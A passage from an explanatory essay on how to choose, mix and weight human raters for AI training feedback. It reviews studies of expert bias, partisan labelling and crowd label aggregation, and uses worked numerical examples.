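4. Their commitments make them favour answers that suit their side, whatever the quality.

If all four steps hold, interested raters will be both more discerning and more biased than others. In signal detection terms, they will have a higher d′, but they will be slow to reject answers that support their side and quick to reject the rest.

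The evidence for these steps is uneven. Gummer and colleagues cite some support for the first step, but the assessors in Baillie and Ruthven's study were interested in many topics they didn't know well. The emissions experiment supports the third step, since workers missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to spot.

The second step is mostly an assumption. An amateur astronomer can follow the subject for decades without taking sides, and someone who never reads about vaccines can still have a firm opinion of them. More research supports the fourth step, though researchers have usually measured people's beliefs or expertise instead of their interest.

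### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave 48 students two invented studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both groups said afterwards that their views had become stronger.

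Ability could make bias worse by helping people find faults in whatever they dislike. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested this by showing Americans a small table of results. In one version, 223 of 298 people who used a skin cream got better, compared with 107 of 128 who didn't use it. More users than non-users got better, but a smaller share of them did (75% against 84%), so the cream seemed to do harm. Other participants saw similar numbers presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream version, but on the gun version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics.

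Later research casts doubt on this. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment and did not find that people who were better with numbers were more biased. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favoured their own party. Thinking harder may therefore reduce mistakes even among people who favour one party.

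People who reach different verdicts on the same evidence are not necessarily reasoning from motives, because they may have started with different beliefs. Suppose a rater reads an argument that is four times as likely to exist if a claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × 4

Two raters may read the same argument and agree that it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. A rater who was undecided should then give the claim an 80% chance, and a rater who had given it 5% should move to about 17%. Both gave the argument the same weight, even though the second rater looks stubborn. If the 5% came from years of study, the second rater's verdict is probably the better one. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of the right verdict to show that a rater is biased.

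### Grant review at the National Institutes of Health

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found such a measure for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score the applications, and NIH funds them almost entirely in order of score. Reviewers know most about work in their own area, but they may also want that area to prosper. In a 2013 draft of the paper, Li quotes a reviewer describing this attitude: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

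Li describes the problem with a simple model. A committee wants to fund an application if its expected quality is above U, the value of spending the money on something else. For an application in the reviewer's own area, the reviewer recommends funding if:

expected quality > U − B

Here B is the benefit the reviewer gets from seeing work in that area funded. If U is 70 and B is 5, the reviewer will recommend an application with an expected quality of 67, although the money would do more good elsewhere. But the reviewer also estimates quality more accurately in that area, so the committee should listen if B is small. If B is too large, the committee does better to ignore the advice.

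A higher success rate for applications close to a reviewer's own work does not prove bias. Suppose applications have an average quality of 50 and the committee funds only those it expects to be above 70. A reviewer who knows little about an area might estimate every application there to be between 40 and 60, so none will succeed. A specialist whose estimates range from 20 to 80 will find some worth funding, even without favouritism.

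To separate the two effects, Li treated reviewers as close to an applicant's area if they had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members of NIH committees serve four-year terms and typically assess eight to ten applications per meeting. Temporary members typically assess one or two and have less influence. The two groups are otherwise similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

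Li also needed to know the quality of rejected applications. These grants require such advanced preliminary results that scientists often publish the work even if they don't get the money. Li matched each application's title to articles the applicant published within a year of the review, which was probably too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then counted the citations those articles had received by 2008. Funded and unfunded applications with similar scores had similar measured quality, so the money does not seem to have affected the measure.

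The analysis then estimated an equation of this form:

chance of funding = a + b₁P + b₂(P × Q) + b₃Q + other factors

P is closeness to permanent reviewers and Q is the quality of the application. The coefficient b₁ measures bias because it is the part of closeness's effect on the chance of funding that doesn't depend on quality. The coefficient b₂ measures expertise because it is how much more closely decisions follow quality when an influential reviewer knows the area.

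Li found both bias and expertise. Each additional permanent reviewer who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points regardless of quality, from an average of 21.4%. But committees with such reviewers also judged quality better. An increase in quality of one standard deviation (51 citations) raised the chance of funding by 1.6 points for an applicant cited by one permanent reviewer, compared with 0.7 points for an applicant cited by one temporary reviewer.

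The estimate of bias depends partly on assuming that quality has a linear effect. When Li divided applications into four groups by quality, having one more permanent reviewer nearby raised the chance of funding by about 1.8 percentage points in the best group but had no clear effect in the other three. Pure favouritism would have helped weak applications as well. In the weakest group, bias towards applicants may have offset the reviewers' greater ability to recognise poor work.

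Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated these applicants like any others, which would have removed both the bias and the extra knowledge. About 2,500 of the 93,558 decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced about 3% fewer citations. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

This advantage is small, and it depends on citations being a good measure of quality. If a whole field overrates a fashionable topic, articles on it will attract citations, and reviewers who favour it will look well informed. Citations also cannot measure work that nobody proposes. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that students from minorities or rural institutions may avoid a field that looks like a club. In Kellogg Insight's *When the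 Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li says that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their work and applications.

The results may not carry over directly to people who rate AI outputs. All the reviewers were scientists, so Li compared close experts with more distant ones, not with people who had no interest in medicine. NIH also bars reviewers from judging their colleagues and co-authors, which removes some of the strongest commitments. Enthusiasts from the general public might have equally strong commitments but less knowledge to offset them.

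### Experts who are harsher on their own subject

Other experts have leaned in the opposite direction. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Two reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5 and rated their own expertise in its subject. Those who claimed more expertise gave harsher scores, with a difference of 0.84 points between the most and least expert. But 90% of the reviewers rated themselves as working in the application's general area or closer, and a more typical difference in expertise (one standard deviation) corresponded to a difference of only 0.15 points.

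Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had found the same pattern in a randomised experiment that hid the applicants' names. They suggest that experts are harsher because they notice more weaknesses. Gallo and colleagues think it less likely that experts are marking down their rivals, because harshness rose steadily with expertise instead of jumping among reviewers close enough to be competitors.

A harsher reviewer may or may not have better judgment. Suppose one proposal has one real fault and another has five, and a reviewer takes off half a point for each fault they notice. The table compares three invented reviewers.

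| Reviewer | Average deduction, one fault | Average deduction, five faults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who notices 80% of faults | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Generalist who notices 40% of faults | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Strict generalist who also takes 0.6 off everything | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The specialist and the strict generalist are equally harsh on average, but the specialist separates the two proposals twice as clearly. Gallo and colleagues could not tell which type their experts resembled because they had no measure of the applications' quality. Agreement between reviewers doesn't settle the question either. Pairs with more expertise agreed about as often as other pairs on whether an application deserved funding, and their scores were slightly further apart.

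These results don't necessarily contradict Li's. Gallo and colleagues studied scores that reviewers gave individually, while Li studied committees that had discussed the applications. A specialist could give most work in the field a low score but argue strongly for the best of it in a meeting. The two studies also measured closeness differently. Reviewers who have cited an applicant may already think well of that person's work, while reviewers who merely know the subject may not. Boudreau, in a review revised in January 2026, notes that causal research on peer review is limited, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

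The direction of any bias in expert ratings matters. A developer who assumed that specialists were too generous to their own subject, and subtracted a fixed amount from their scores, could make the error worse.

### Beliefs and labels for toxic language

Labels for hateful or toxic language are closer to the feedback that developers use to train AI models. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers. The crowd workers applied the hate speech label more often, and models trained on the activists' labels performed better. These results suggest that committed and knowledgeable people may apply a category more carefully than people who rarely think about it. They don't prove that the activists were right, because a model can learn consistent mistakes as easily as correct labels.

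*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) looked at the beliefs behind such labels. In two online studies, people with a range of backgrounds and political views rated posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English (a dialect) or vulgarity. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

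This kind of bias would be harder for developers to correct than general strictness. Suppose one rater gives anti-Black posts a 4 and posts in African American English a 2 on a five-point toxicity scale, while another does the reverse. Both raters average 3, so adjusting for each person's average would change nothing. Recruiting more raters would only move the label towards whichever view was more common. The biased labels can then affect a finished product. In a case study of a popular toxicity detector, *Annotators with Attitudes* found that the detector's scores reflected only some of the beliefs people hold.

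This research concerns people's beliefs, not their interest or knowledge. Some of the bias against the dialect could come from ignorance, since a rater who doesn't know an expression may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. Learning more about the subject would reduce that rater's bias. This weakens the argument that interest leads to bias, because the knowledge in step three may correct some of the leanings in step four.

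### Partisan fact-checkers

Volunteers who check political claims more clearly have both an interest in the subject and political commitments. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, studied Birdwatch, a Twitter programme (now called Community Notes) in which users wrote notes on misleading tweets and rated one another's notes. Users were more likely to write negative notes about tweets from the other political side and to rate that side's notes as unhelpful. Partisanship predicted these judgments much better than the content of the tweets and notes did.

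The first result could come from how volunteers choose what to check. Suppose each side posts 50 misleading tweets, and a volunteer flags 40 from opponents and 10 from allies. Every flag is correct, but the selection is biased, and anyone who counts the flags will conclude that one side misleads people four times as often as the other. Allen and colleagues therefore caution that their findings don't show that Birdwatch fails to identify misleading posts.

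Developers can prevent this problem by assigning items to raters instead of letting them choose. Assignment would not prevent the bias suggested by the second result, in which people marked down notes from their opponents. Those notes may really have been less helpful, but each side marked down the other's, and both sides can't have written the worse notes.

Hiding who wrote a note might reduce bias, though people can often guess the author's politics from the argument. Similarly, raters of chatbot answers may not know which company built the chatbot, but they can see which side an answer supports.

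### Strong beliefs and AI arguments

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested how well people with strong beliefs about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical, could judge factual claims about it with help from AI. Some participants consulted a single AI adviser, while others read a debate between two AI systems arguing for opposite answers. Debate led to more accurate judgments than a single adviser. It helped people with mainstream beliefs the most, but it also moved sceptics towards the right answers.

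The smaller benefit for sceptics is not clear evidence of motivated reasoning, because sceptics who started further from the truth would need more evidence to reach it, however fairly they read the debate. In the Bayes' rule example above, the rater who began at 5% treated the argument fairly but still thought the claim was probably false.

A single AI system can also weaken strong beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI model that tried to persuade them it was false. Their belief fell by about 20% on average. The model answered the particular reasons each person had given, which may explain the drop.

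Raters get much less help than this. They may spend only a minute or two on a pair of answers, and both answers may lack the best case against what they believe. The keen amateur who thinks antibiotics cure colds would probably listen to a good explanation, but an answer that only recommends rest and fluids doesn't provide one.

### When does a strong view make judgment worse?

On a question with a known answer, a strong view helps if it is right. Suppose that raters with no view judge 65% of disputed answers correctly. Raters with a strong view judge 95% of them correctly when the view is right, but only 20% when it is wrong. If their views are right a share p of the time, their overall accuracy is:

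0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

This is higher than 65% if p is above 0.6. A pharmacist with firm views on antibiotics will easily pass this threshold, while the keen amateur with a wrong belief about colds will fail almost every question that depends on that belief. Both may feel equally certain, and Jones and colleagues found that very confident answers were often wrong. Developers therefore need to know whether a rater's beliefs are correct, and they can learn little about this from how strongly the rater holds them.

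Screening out raters with strong views would remove experts, such as pharmacists, as well as amateurs. Researchers would be most tempted to do this on disputed topics, where raters with no view may know too little to recognise a false claim.

The quantity p has no meaning for questions of value, because two people can disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about religion without either being mistaken. Whether developers should treat such a disagreement as an error depends on the role they have given the raters.

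A strong view can still lead to poor judgment on these questions if it makes people apply their own principles unevenly. For example, a rater might object to a joke about one political party but accept the same joke about another. Developers can test for this by swapping the parties' names and checking whether the verdict changes. The test doesn't require a gold label, and it wouldn't penalise someone who dislikes all political jokes. But it works only if the two versions are equivalent. A claim of corruption may be true of one party and false of the other, in which case a fair rater should judge the two versions differently.

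Many ratings depend on both facts and values. Whether an expression is an insult in a particular dialect is a question of fact, while how many insults a website should allow is a question of value. If developers ask only whether a post is toxic, they can't tell whether two raters disagree because one misunderstood the words or because they have different standards.

### Knowledge that gold labels lack

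When a knowledgeable rater disagrees with a gold label, the label may be wrong. A medical guideline may have changed since someone wrote the label, or the question may have an exception that only a specialist would notice.

Suppose the gold labels for 100 yes-or-no questions contain ten mistakes. A specialist answers 95 correctly and gets five wrong, all on questions where the labels are right. The specialist will disagree with 15 labels and score 85%. A rater who matches every label will score 100% but have only 90 correct answers. Developers who keep the highest scorers would keep the worse rater, and might conclude that the specialist was biased.

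Experts also disagree with one another more than one might expect. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and used 89,284 in their main analysis. They predicted that reviewers chosen for their expertise in an application's subject would agree more. Instead, after adjusting for review depth and other factors, they found about 15% more disagreement in expert reviews. In-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement than those by ordinary panel members.

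Because the researchers counted expert reviews as in-depth too, the two effects partly cancel out. Experts disagreed roughly 10% more than ordinary panel members, a difference of less than 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. The opposite signs still suggest that a more thorough review reduces disagreement, while specialist knowledge slightly increases it. However, the funders did not assign reviewers at random and may have sent the more difficult applications to outside experts.

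The greater disagreement among experts could mean that they noticed different things or that they had different commitments. Hesselberg and colleagues had no measure of which reviews were right. They found that only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so a few people with unusual standards don't explain most of it. But a bias that all the experts share would not appear as disagreement.

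Some scientists see disagreement as a good sign. In an experiment by the economist Richard Carson and colleagues, biomedical researchers chose between projects with different sets of review scores. They tended to prefer projects on which reviewers disagreed, and this preference was strongest among those with the most expertise in a proposal's subject. Taking these preferences into account would change the decision for about 10% of projects.

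This makes sense for research, where one great discovery can make up for several failures. It makes less sense for an answer about the dose of a medicine, where being daring has little benefit. If experts disagree about such an answer, though, developers have good reason to check the gold label before deciding that some of them are biased.

### The biases of uninterested raters

Replacing committed raters with people who don't care about the subject might not remove bias. Someone who can't or won't check the facts has to judge an answer by features such as its length or the confident tone that misled the crowd workers in Hosking's experiment. Interest does not always prevent this, since Arena's visitors, many of them probably hobbyists, also favoured longer answers.

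Whether biased experts or ignorant outsiders give better ratings depends on how many people rate each answer. If everyone in a group has the same lean, and the rest of their errors are independent, then:

average squared error = lean² + scatter² / number of raters

Suppose experts score answers 5 points too high on a 100-point scale when they like the conclusion, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose outsiders are unbiased, but their individual scores have a standard deviation of 15.

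| Raters per answer | Experts | Outsiders without a lean | Outsiders with a lean of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 225 | 261 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 81 |
| 20 | 30 | 11 | 47 |

A single expert is better than a single outsider, because the outsider's scores are much less reliable. With five raters per answer, the two groups are equally good. With 20, the outsiders are better, because averaging removes most of their random error but none of the experts' bias.

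If the outsiders overrate confident answers by 6 points, they do worse than the experts no matter how many of them rate each answer (last column). The argument for choosing uninterested raters therefore depends on their biases being smaller than the experts', and none of these studies measured both groups' biases on the same answers.

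## How should raters be chosen, mixed and weighted?

Which raters to hire depends on how many people will judge each answer, because averaging their scores reduces random scatter but not a bias they share. If b is the shared bias, σ the scatter and n the number of raters, the average squared error is b² + σ²/n. The table applies this formula to invented experts, who score consistently but share a 6-point bias (b = 6, σ = 8), and invented novices, who are less biased but vary much more (b = 2, σ = 20).

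| Raters per answer | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 404 |
| 5 | 49 | 84 |
| 11 | 42 | 40 |
| 16 | 40 | 29 |

With 11 or more raters per answer, the novices have a smaller error than the same number of experts. Thirteen novices have an error of 35, while the error of these experts can't fall below 36 however many are hired. Five novices also have a smaller error than one expert, so a developer who could hire either for the same money should choose the novices.

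Developers often pay for only one rating per comparison, as OpenAI did for most comparisons in its InstructGPT project. This favours experts less than it seems to, because a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons and training averages out much of the raters' scatter. Training doesn't average out a bias the raters share, so bias can do more harm to a trained model than the first row of the table suggests.

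### Mixing raters

Averaging the scores of experts with opposite biases can offset those biases. If surgeons score advice to operate on a bad back 6 points too high, and physiotherapists score it 6 points too low, the average of one surgeon's score and one physiotherapist's has a mean squared error of 32, compared with 40 for the average of 16 surgeons. With eight of each, the error falls to 4. With 12 surgeons and four physiotherapists, it is 13, because the average is still 3 points too high.

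Balancing a panel by profession works when developers average scores. If they count votes instead, and each profession votes as a bloc, a balanced panel will produce a tie.

Experts and novices can also complement each other. A panel of four novices from the table has an error of 104. Adding a fifth novice lowers it to 84, while adding an expert lowers it to 74, or to 57 if the expert's score gets half the total weight. But in a large panel, the experts' bias outweighs their consistency, so 16 novices and four experts with equal weights do slightly worse than 20 novices.

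All of these figures assume that raters make their random errors independently. If the errors of any two raters on the same answer have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

expected squared error = b² + σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1 raises the error of 16 novices from 29 to 66.5, about the same as for six independent novices. However many more the developer hires, the error will stay above 44, so 16 independent experts would do better than any number of these novices.

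Errors can become correlated when several raters are misled by the same confident wording or consult the same chatbot. Some items also mislead nearly everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a project in which people marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, which made them agree with one another more than their accuracy justified.

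### Estimating quality without asking about interest

To use these formulas, developers need to know how accurate their raters are. Hidden gold items give a direct but rough estimate. A rater who gets 80 of 100 gold items right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 72% and 88%. Experts also have to spend time writing the gold labels.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things. The method has four steps:

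1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true, and work out how often each rater gives each label to each kind of item.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For raters who accept or reject AI answers, the calculation in step 3 is:

chance that the answer is wrong ∝ share of answers that are wrong × chance of each rater's verdict if it is wrong

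The method repeats the calculation for a correct answer, then scales the two results so they add up to 100%. The table adapts a worked example by Passonneau and Carpenter, in which 20% of answers are wrong.

| | Rejects wrong answers | Rejects correct answers | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Reject |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Reject |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Accept |

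If the answer is wrong, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. If it is correct, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The answer therefore has only an 11% chance of being wrong, although two of the three raters rejected it. This is because raters 1 and 2 often reject correct answers, while rater 3 rarely accepts a wrong one.

This method accounts for bored raters without measuring boredom. Someone who rejects 10% of answers regardless of quality has no effect on the result, because they are as likely to reject a correct answer as a wrong one. A suspicious rater who rejects too many answers still contributes, since the calculation adjusts for that tendency. When wrong and correct answers are equally common and raters make both kinds of mistake equally often, a rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five combined who are right 60% of the time.

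The gain over a simple vote varies. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 words in example sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. Crowdsourcing the labels cost less than half as much as using trained annotators, and the method assigned high certainty to most labels, even for words on which the trained annotators had often disagreed. But this certainty comes from the method's own assumptions, so it isn't an independent check of accuracy.

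*Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) collected five crowd judgments of relevance on each of 4,991 web pages and compared the combined verdicts with those of official assessors. Majority voting matched the assessors on 79.9% of pages, and Dawid–Skene weighting matched them on 79.8%. Weighting may not have helped because the workers were about equally good, or because each had judged too few pages to reveal their differences.

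### When most raters share a mistake

Dawid–Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once we know the true label, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. A popular false belief breaks this assumption. Suppose seven amateurs who think antibiotics cure colds and three pharmacists who know better judge 100 answers about colds. The method starts with the majority vote, which approves the answers that recommend antibiotics. Measured against those labels, the amateurs appear to be almost always right and the pharmacists almost always wrong. The method then counts each pharmacist's objection as further evidence for antibiotics and becomes nearly certain of the wrong labels.

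More repetitions can't correct this. The votes are equally consistent with the three pharmacists being right and the seven amateurs wrong, and the method reached the opposite result only because it started from the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point about raters who deliberately give wrong answers. The method can make good use of one such rater's answers, but if there are too many such raters, it can't distinguish them from the truthful ones.

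*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists extensions of the method that allow for difficult items, groups of similar workers and correlated behaviour. These could detect that the seven amateurs vote as a block and count them as fewer than seven independent opinions, but the votes alone still wouldn't show whether the block is right. A few gold items about colds would show this, as long as the person who writes the gold labels doesn't share the amateurs' belief.

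### Weighting and matching by topic

Raters rarely know every subject equally well, so a single quality score per person can mislead. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of items and two groups of workers, in which the error rate of Dawid–Skene falls much more slowly than that of a majority vote as the number of items grows.

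Suppose a pharmacist judges 95% of medical answers and 60% of legal answers correctly, and a lawyer does the reverse. Their overall accuracy is the same, so weighting their judgments by overall accuracy would make any disagreement between them a tie. Weighting by accuracy on each topic would favor the pharmacist on questions about medicines, where the pharmacist has about a 93% chance of being right when they disagree.

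Separate weights need a lot more data, since a developer with 20 topics has to estimate 20 accuracies for each person. One compromise is to start from the rater's overall record and adjust it as evidence accumulates:

estimated accuracy on a topic = (correct on the topic + k × overall accuracy) / (items on the topic + k)

The constant k sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate. With k = 16, a rater who is 80% accurate overall and gets four out of four tax questions right has an estimated accuracy on tax of 84%. If the same rater gets 40 out of 40 right, the estimate rises to 94%.

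Developers can also use topics to decide who sees an item. *Pick-A-Crowd* (Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux, 2013) matched people to tasks by the pages they had liked on Facebook. This comes close to a direct test of selecting raters for domain interest. More than 170 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, joined a Facebook app that could read their likes. The tasks were to identify footballers, actors, bands, authors, films and anime characters in pictures, and to answer questions about cricket. The researchers tried several ways of choosing the most suitable people and compared each group's majority answer with that of the first workers to take the same task on Mechanical Turk.

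The most successful method counted how many of a person's liked pages matched the description of the task. Five people chosen this way got 85% right on average, compared with 62% for the first five workers to arrive and 66% for the first three. The cricket questions exaggerate the difference, because the first workers to arrive got almost none of them right. Without them, the five matched people averaged 87% and the first five workers 72%.

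Amazon's "Master workers" averaged only 54%, despite their good records. They did well on actors but scored 10% on footballers and anime characters, below the 20% expected from guessing among five answers, though they may have skipped many of the pictures. A good general record is evidently a poor guide to whether someone can recognise a footballer.

These results are much more favourable to interest than those from Kazai's experiment, where the workers who claimed to know most about a topic judged it least accurately. Facebook likes may reflect interest more accurately than such claims, because people had no reason to like a page about cricket in order to get work. Fans could also use what they already knew in these tasks, since someone who follows a sport will recognise its players without special effort. The experiment therefore supports the idea that interest helps through knowledge,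 but doesn't show that interested people pay more attention.

Likes were still an imperfect guide to an individual's accuracy. People with more than 30 relevant likes were usually accurate, but those with few ranged from very poor to excellent. Some people know a subject well and never mention it on Facebook. A developer who relied on likes would miss these people, but could find them with a short test.

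### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

In 2022, OpenAI preferred raters who agreed with its researchers. According to Coyne, the researchers also scored applicants' responses to sensitive prompts and asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups. That question relied on self-reported familiarity, which can be misleading.

Choosing raters who agree with the researchers should reduce the scatter in their ratings and move their bias towards the researchers' own. This suits a project in which raters extend the designers' judgment. If the task is to establish facts, however, the chosen raters are all likely to share any mistakes the researchers make.

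Anthropic instead chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with its models, and removed only a few whose work was very poor. Its researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the dataset about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They accepted a larger σ in the formula in return for a larger n. But someone who writes interesting prompts won't necessarily notice a false claim in the reply. Coyne also points out that Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which diluted their independent judgment. Such discussions can correct misunderstandings but can also make raters' errors more correlated.

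OpenAI reported that its screened raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed about 77% of the time. The screening evidently didn't make OpenAI's raters unusually consistent, though agreement doesn't measure accuracy. Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with their workers only about 63% of the time.

### The move to subject experts

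As models improved, developers began looking for raters with specialist knowledge. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 data annotators, most of them generalists, and planned a tenfold increase in its specialist team. A month later, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion. Mercor recruits professionals to produce and check training data, and said it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average.

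Developers' spending shows that they expect expertise to help, and one test of difficult questions suggests why. For *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues hired specialists to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Highly educated people from other fields answered 34% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Their effort clearly didn't make up for their lack of knowledge, though the gap is probably wider than it would be in everyday work, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong.

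Expertise doesn't remove the need for several ratings per comparison. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared human and AI work from their own occupations, and they agreed with one another about 71% of the time. A developer who uses one expert per comparison will therefore get fairly noisy labels on similar work.

Experts can also write scoring criteria instead of rating every answer. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write detailed criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model then applied them. This lets a developer apply an expert's knowledge to as many answers as it wants to score. But a mistake in a criterion can affect every answer scored with it, so the criteria deserve more checking than a single rating.

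None of these three projects trained one model on specialists' ratings and another on generalists' ratings of the same answers. That comparison would show whether expert raters improve a model. It would be useful to a developer only if both groups had the same budget, because one specialist might cost as much as several generalists.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Asking people to support each judgment with evidence is a cheaper way to improve ratings. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to various searches. In one version, workers gave only a verdict. In another, they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. In a third, four more workers each saw the first worker's verdict and sentences, and could confirm or change the verdict.

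| Version | One worker | Worker and one reviewer | Five workers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65% | – | 86% |
| Verdict and supporting sentences | 80% | – | 92% |
| First verdict reviewed by others | – | 85% | 96% |

The researchers ignored the copied sentences when calculating the accuracies in the second row, so the improvement came from better verdicts. Having to find evidence may have made workers read more of the page. It may also have put off workers who only wanted to click, in which case part of the benefit came from who took the job. Workers who did at least 20 tasks were slower at first when they had to copy sentences, but eventually took about as long as those who only gave a verdict.

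Two people who could see each other's reasons did about as well as five who worked alone. The reviewers introduced no new errors and corrected 82% of the first worker's mistakes, which fits the rise from 80% to 96% with four reviewers. One worker marked a page about dog adoption as definitely irrelevant but copied sentences that showed the opposite. A reviewer concluded that the verdict was a slip and corrected it. The slip would have been much harder to notice from the verdict alone.

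Kutlu and colleagues asked for supporting sentences in their larger study too, but accuracy reached only about 80% with five workers, compared with 92% in the first experiment. They had halved the pay, chosen the pages differently and used archived copies. Everyone in the larger study had to copy sentences, so it can't show how much copying them helped. It does cast doubt on keeping only workers who had copied similar sentences, which raised accuracy from 92% to 96% in the first experiment but lowered it from 79.9% to 77.9% in the second.

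The raters' reasons also exposed mistakes by the official assessors. The researchers examined 200 pages on which the crowd's combined verdict had differed from the assessor's, and judged each page themselves before looking at either verdict. They sided with the assessor on about half. On another fifth, they concluded that the assessor had made a clear error, and most of the remaining disagreements were matters of opinion. Developers who drop raters for missing gold items could likewise use the raters' reasons to check whether the gold labels were right.

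### Skipping, switching and fatigue

Some raters would rather admit that they don't know. One Mechanical Turk worker commented on the cricket questions in the study by Difallah and colleagues, "I had no idea what to answer to most questions". Suppose a rater knows which answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons and guesses the rest. The developer gets about 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, but would get 60 correct labels and no wrong ones if the rater could skip the comparisons they would otherwise guess.

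Letting raters skip questions removes guesses but not confident mistakes, because a keen amateur who is wrong about antibiotics would still answer. Raters will also guess if a skipped item earns nothing, and bored ones may skip everything if skipping pays as much as answering. Letting raters choose their topics has a similar drawback to relying on volunteers, since people who choose a topic may share opinions about it. Difallah and colleagues partly avoided this by assigning the tasks themselves.

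Frequent changes of topic can make ratings worse, even though varied work may relieve boredom. Kutlu and colleagues had workers judge the relevance of the same 370 web pages either one topic at a time or with the topics in random order. The workers' combined verdicts were 78.1% accurate when they stayed on one topic and 67.3% accurate when they switched. Some workers who switched rated too many pages as relevant, and the researchers suggest that these workers never settled on a standard for any one topic. A developer who wants to rotate raters among topics should therefore probably do it between batches, not between items.

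Fatigue is a plausible reason to limit shifts, and Anthropic's testers rejected far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests than early in a session. But we can't tell from this how long a rater can work before accuracy falls, or how much a break helps. Mortágua built a system that chooses raters by their past accuracy, mood and tiredness, and it led to fewer labelling errors than choosing by past accuracy alone. But the raters were simulated, and in the main tests each was programmed to do 2% or 4% worse when tired. Choosing rested raters was therefore bound to help, so the result can't show how much fatigue harms real people's work.

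Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working under prolonged stress may also change which answers raters reward, perhaps in favor of ones that offer immediate and intense emotional reassurance. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and averaging would not remove the shift. Suppose rested raters prefer a measured answer to a very emotional one 60% of the time, and stressed raters do so 35% of the time. If 60% of the ratings come from stressed raters, the measured answer wins only 45% of comparisons, and the reward model will score the emotional answer higher.

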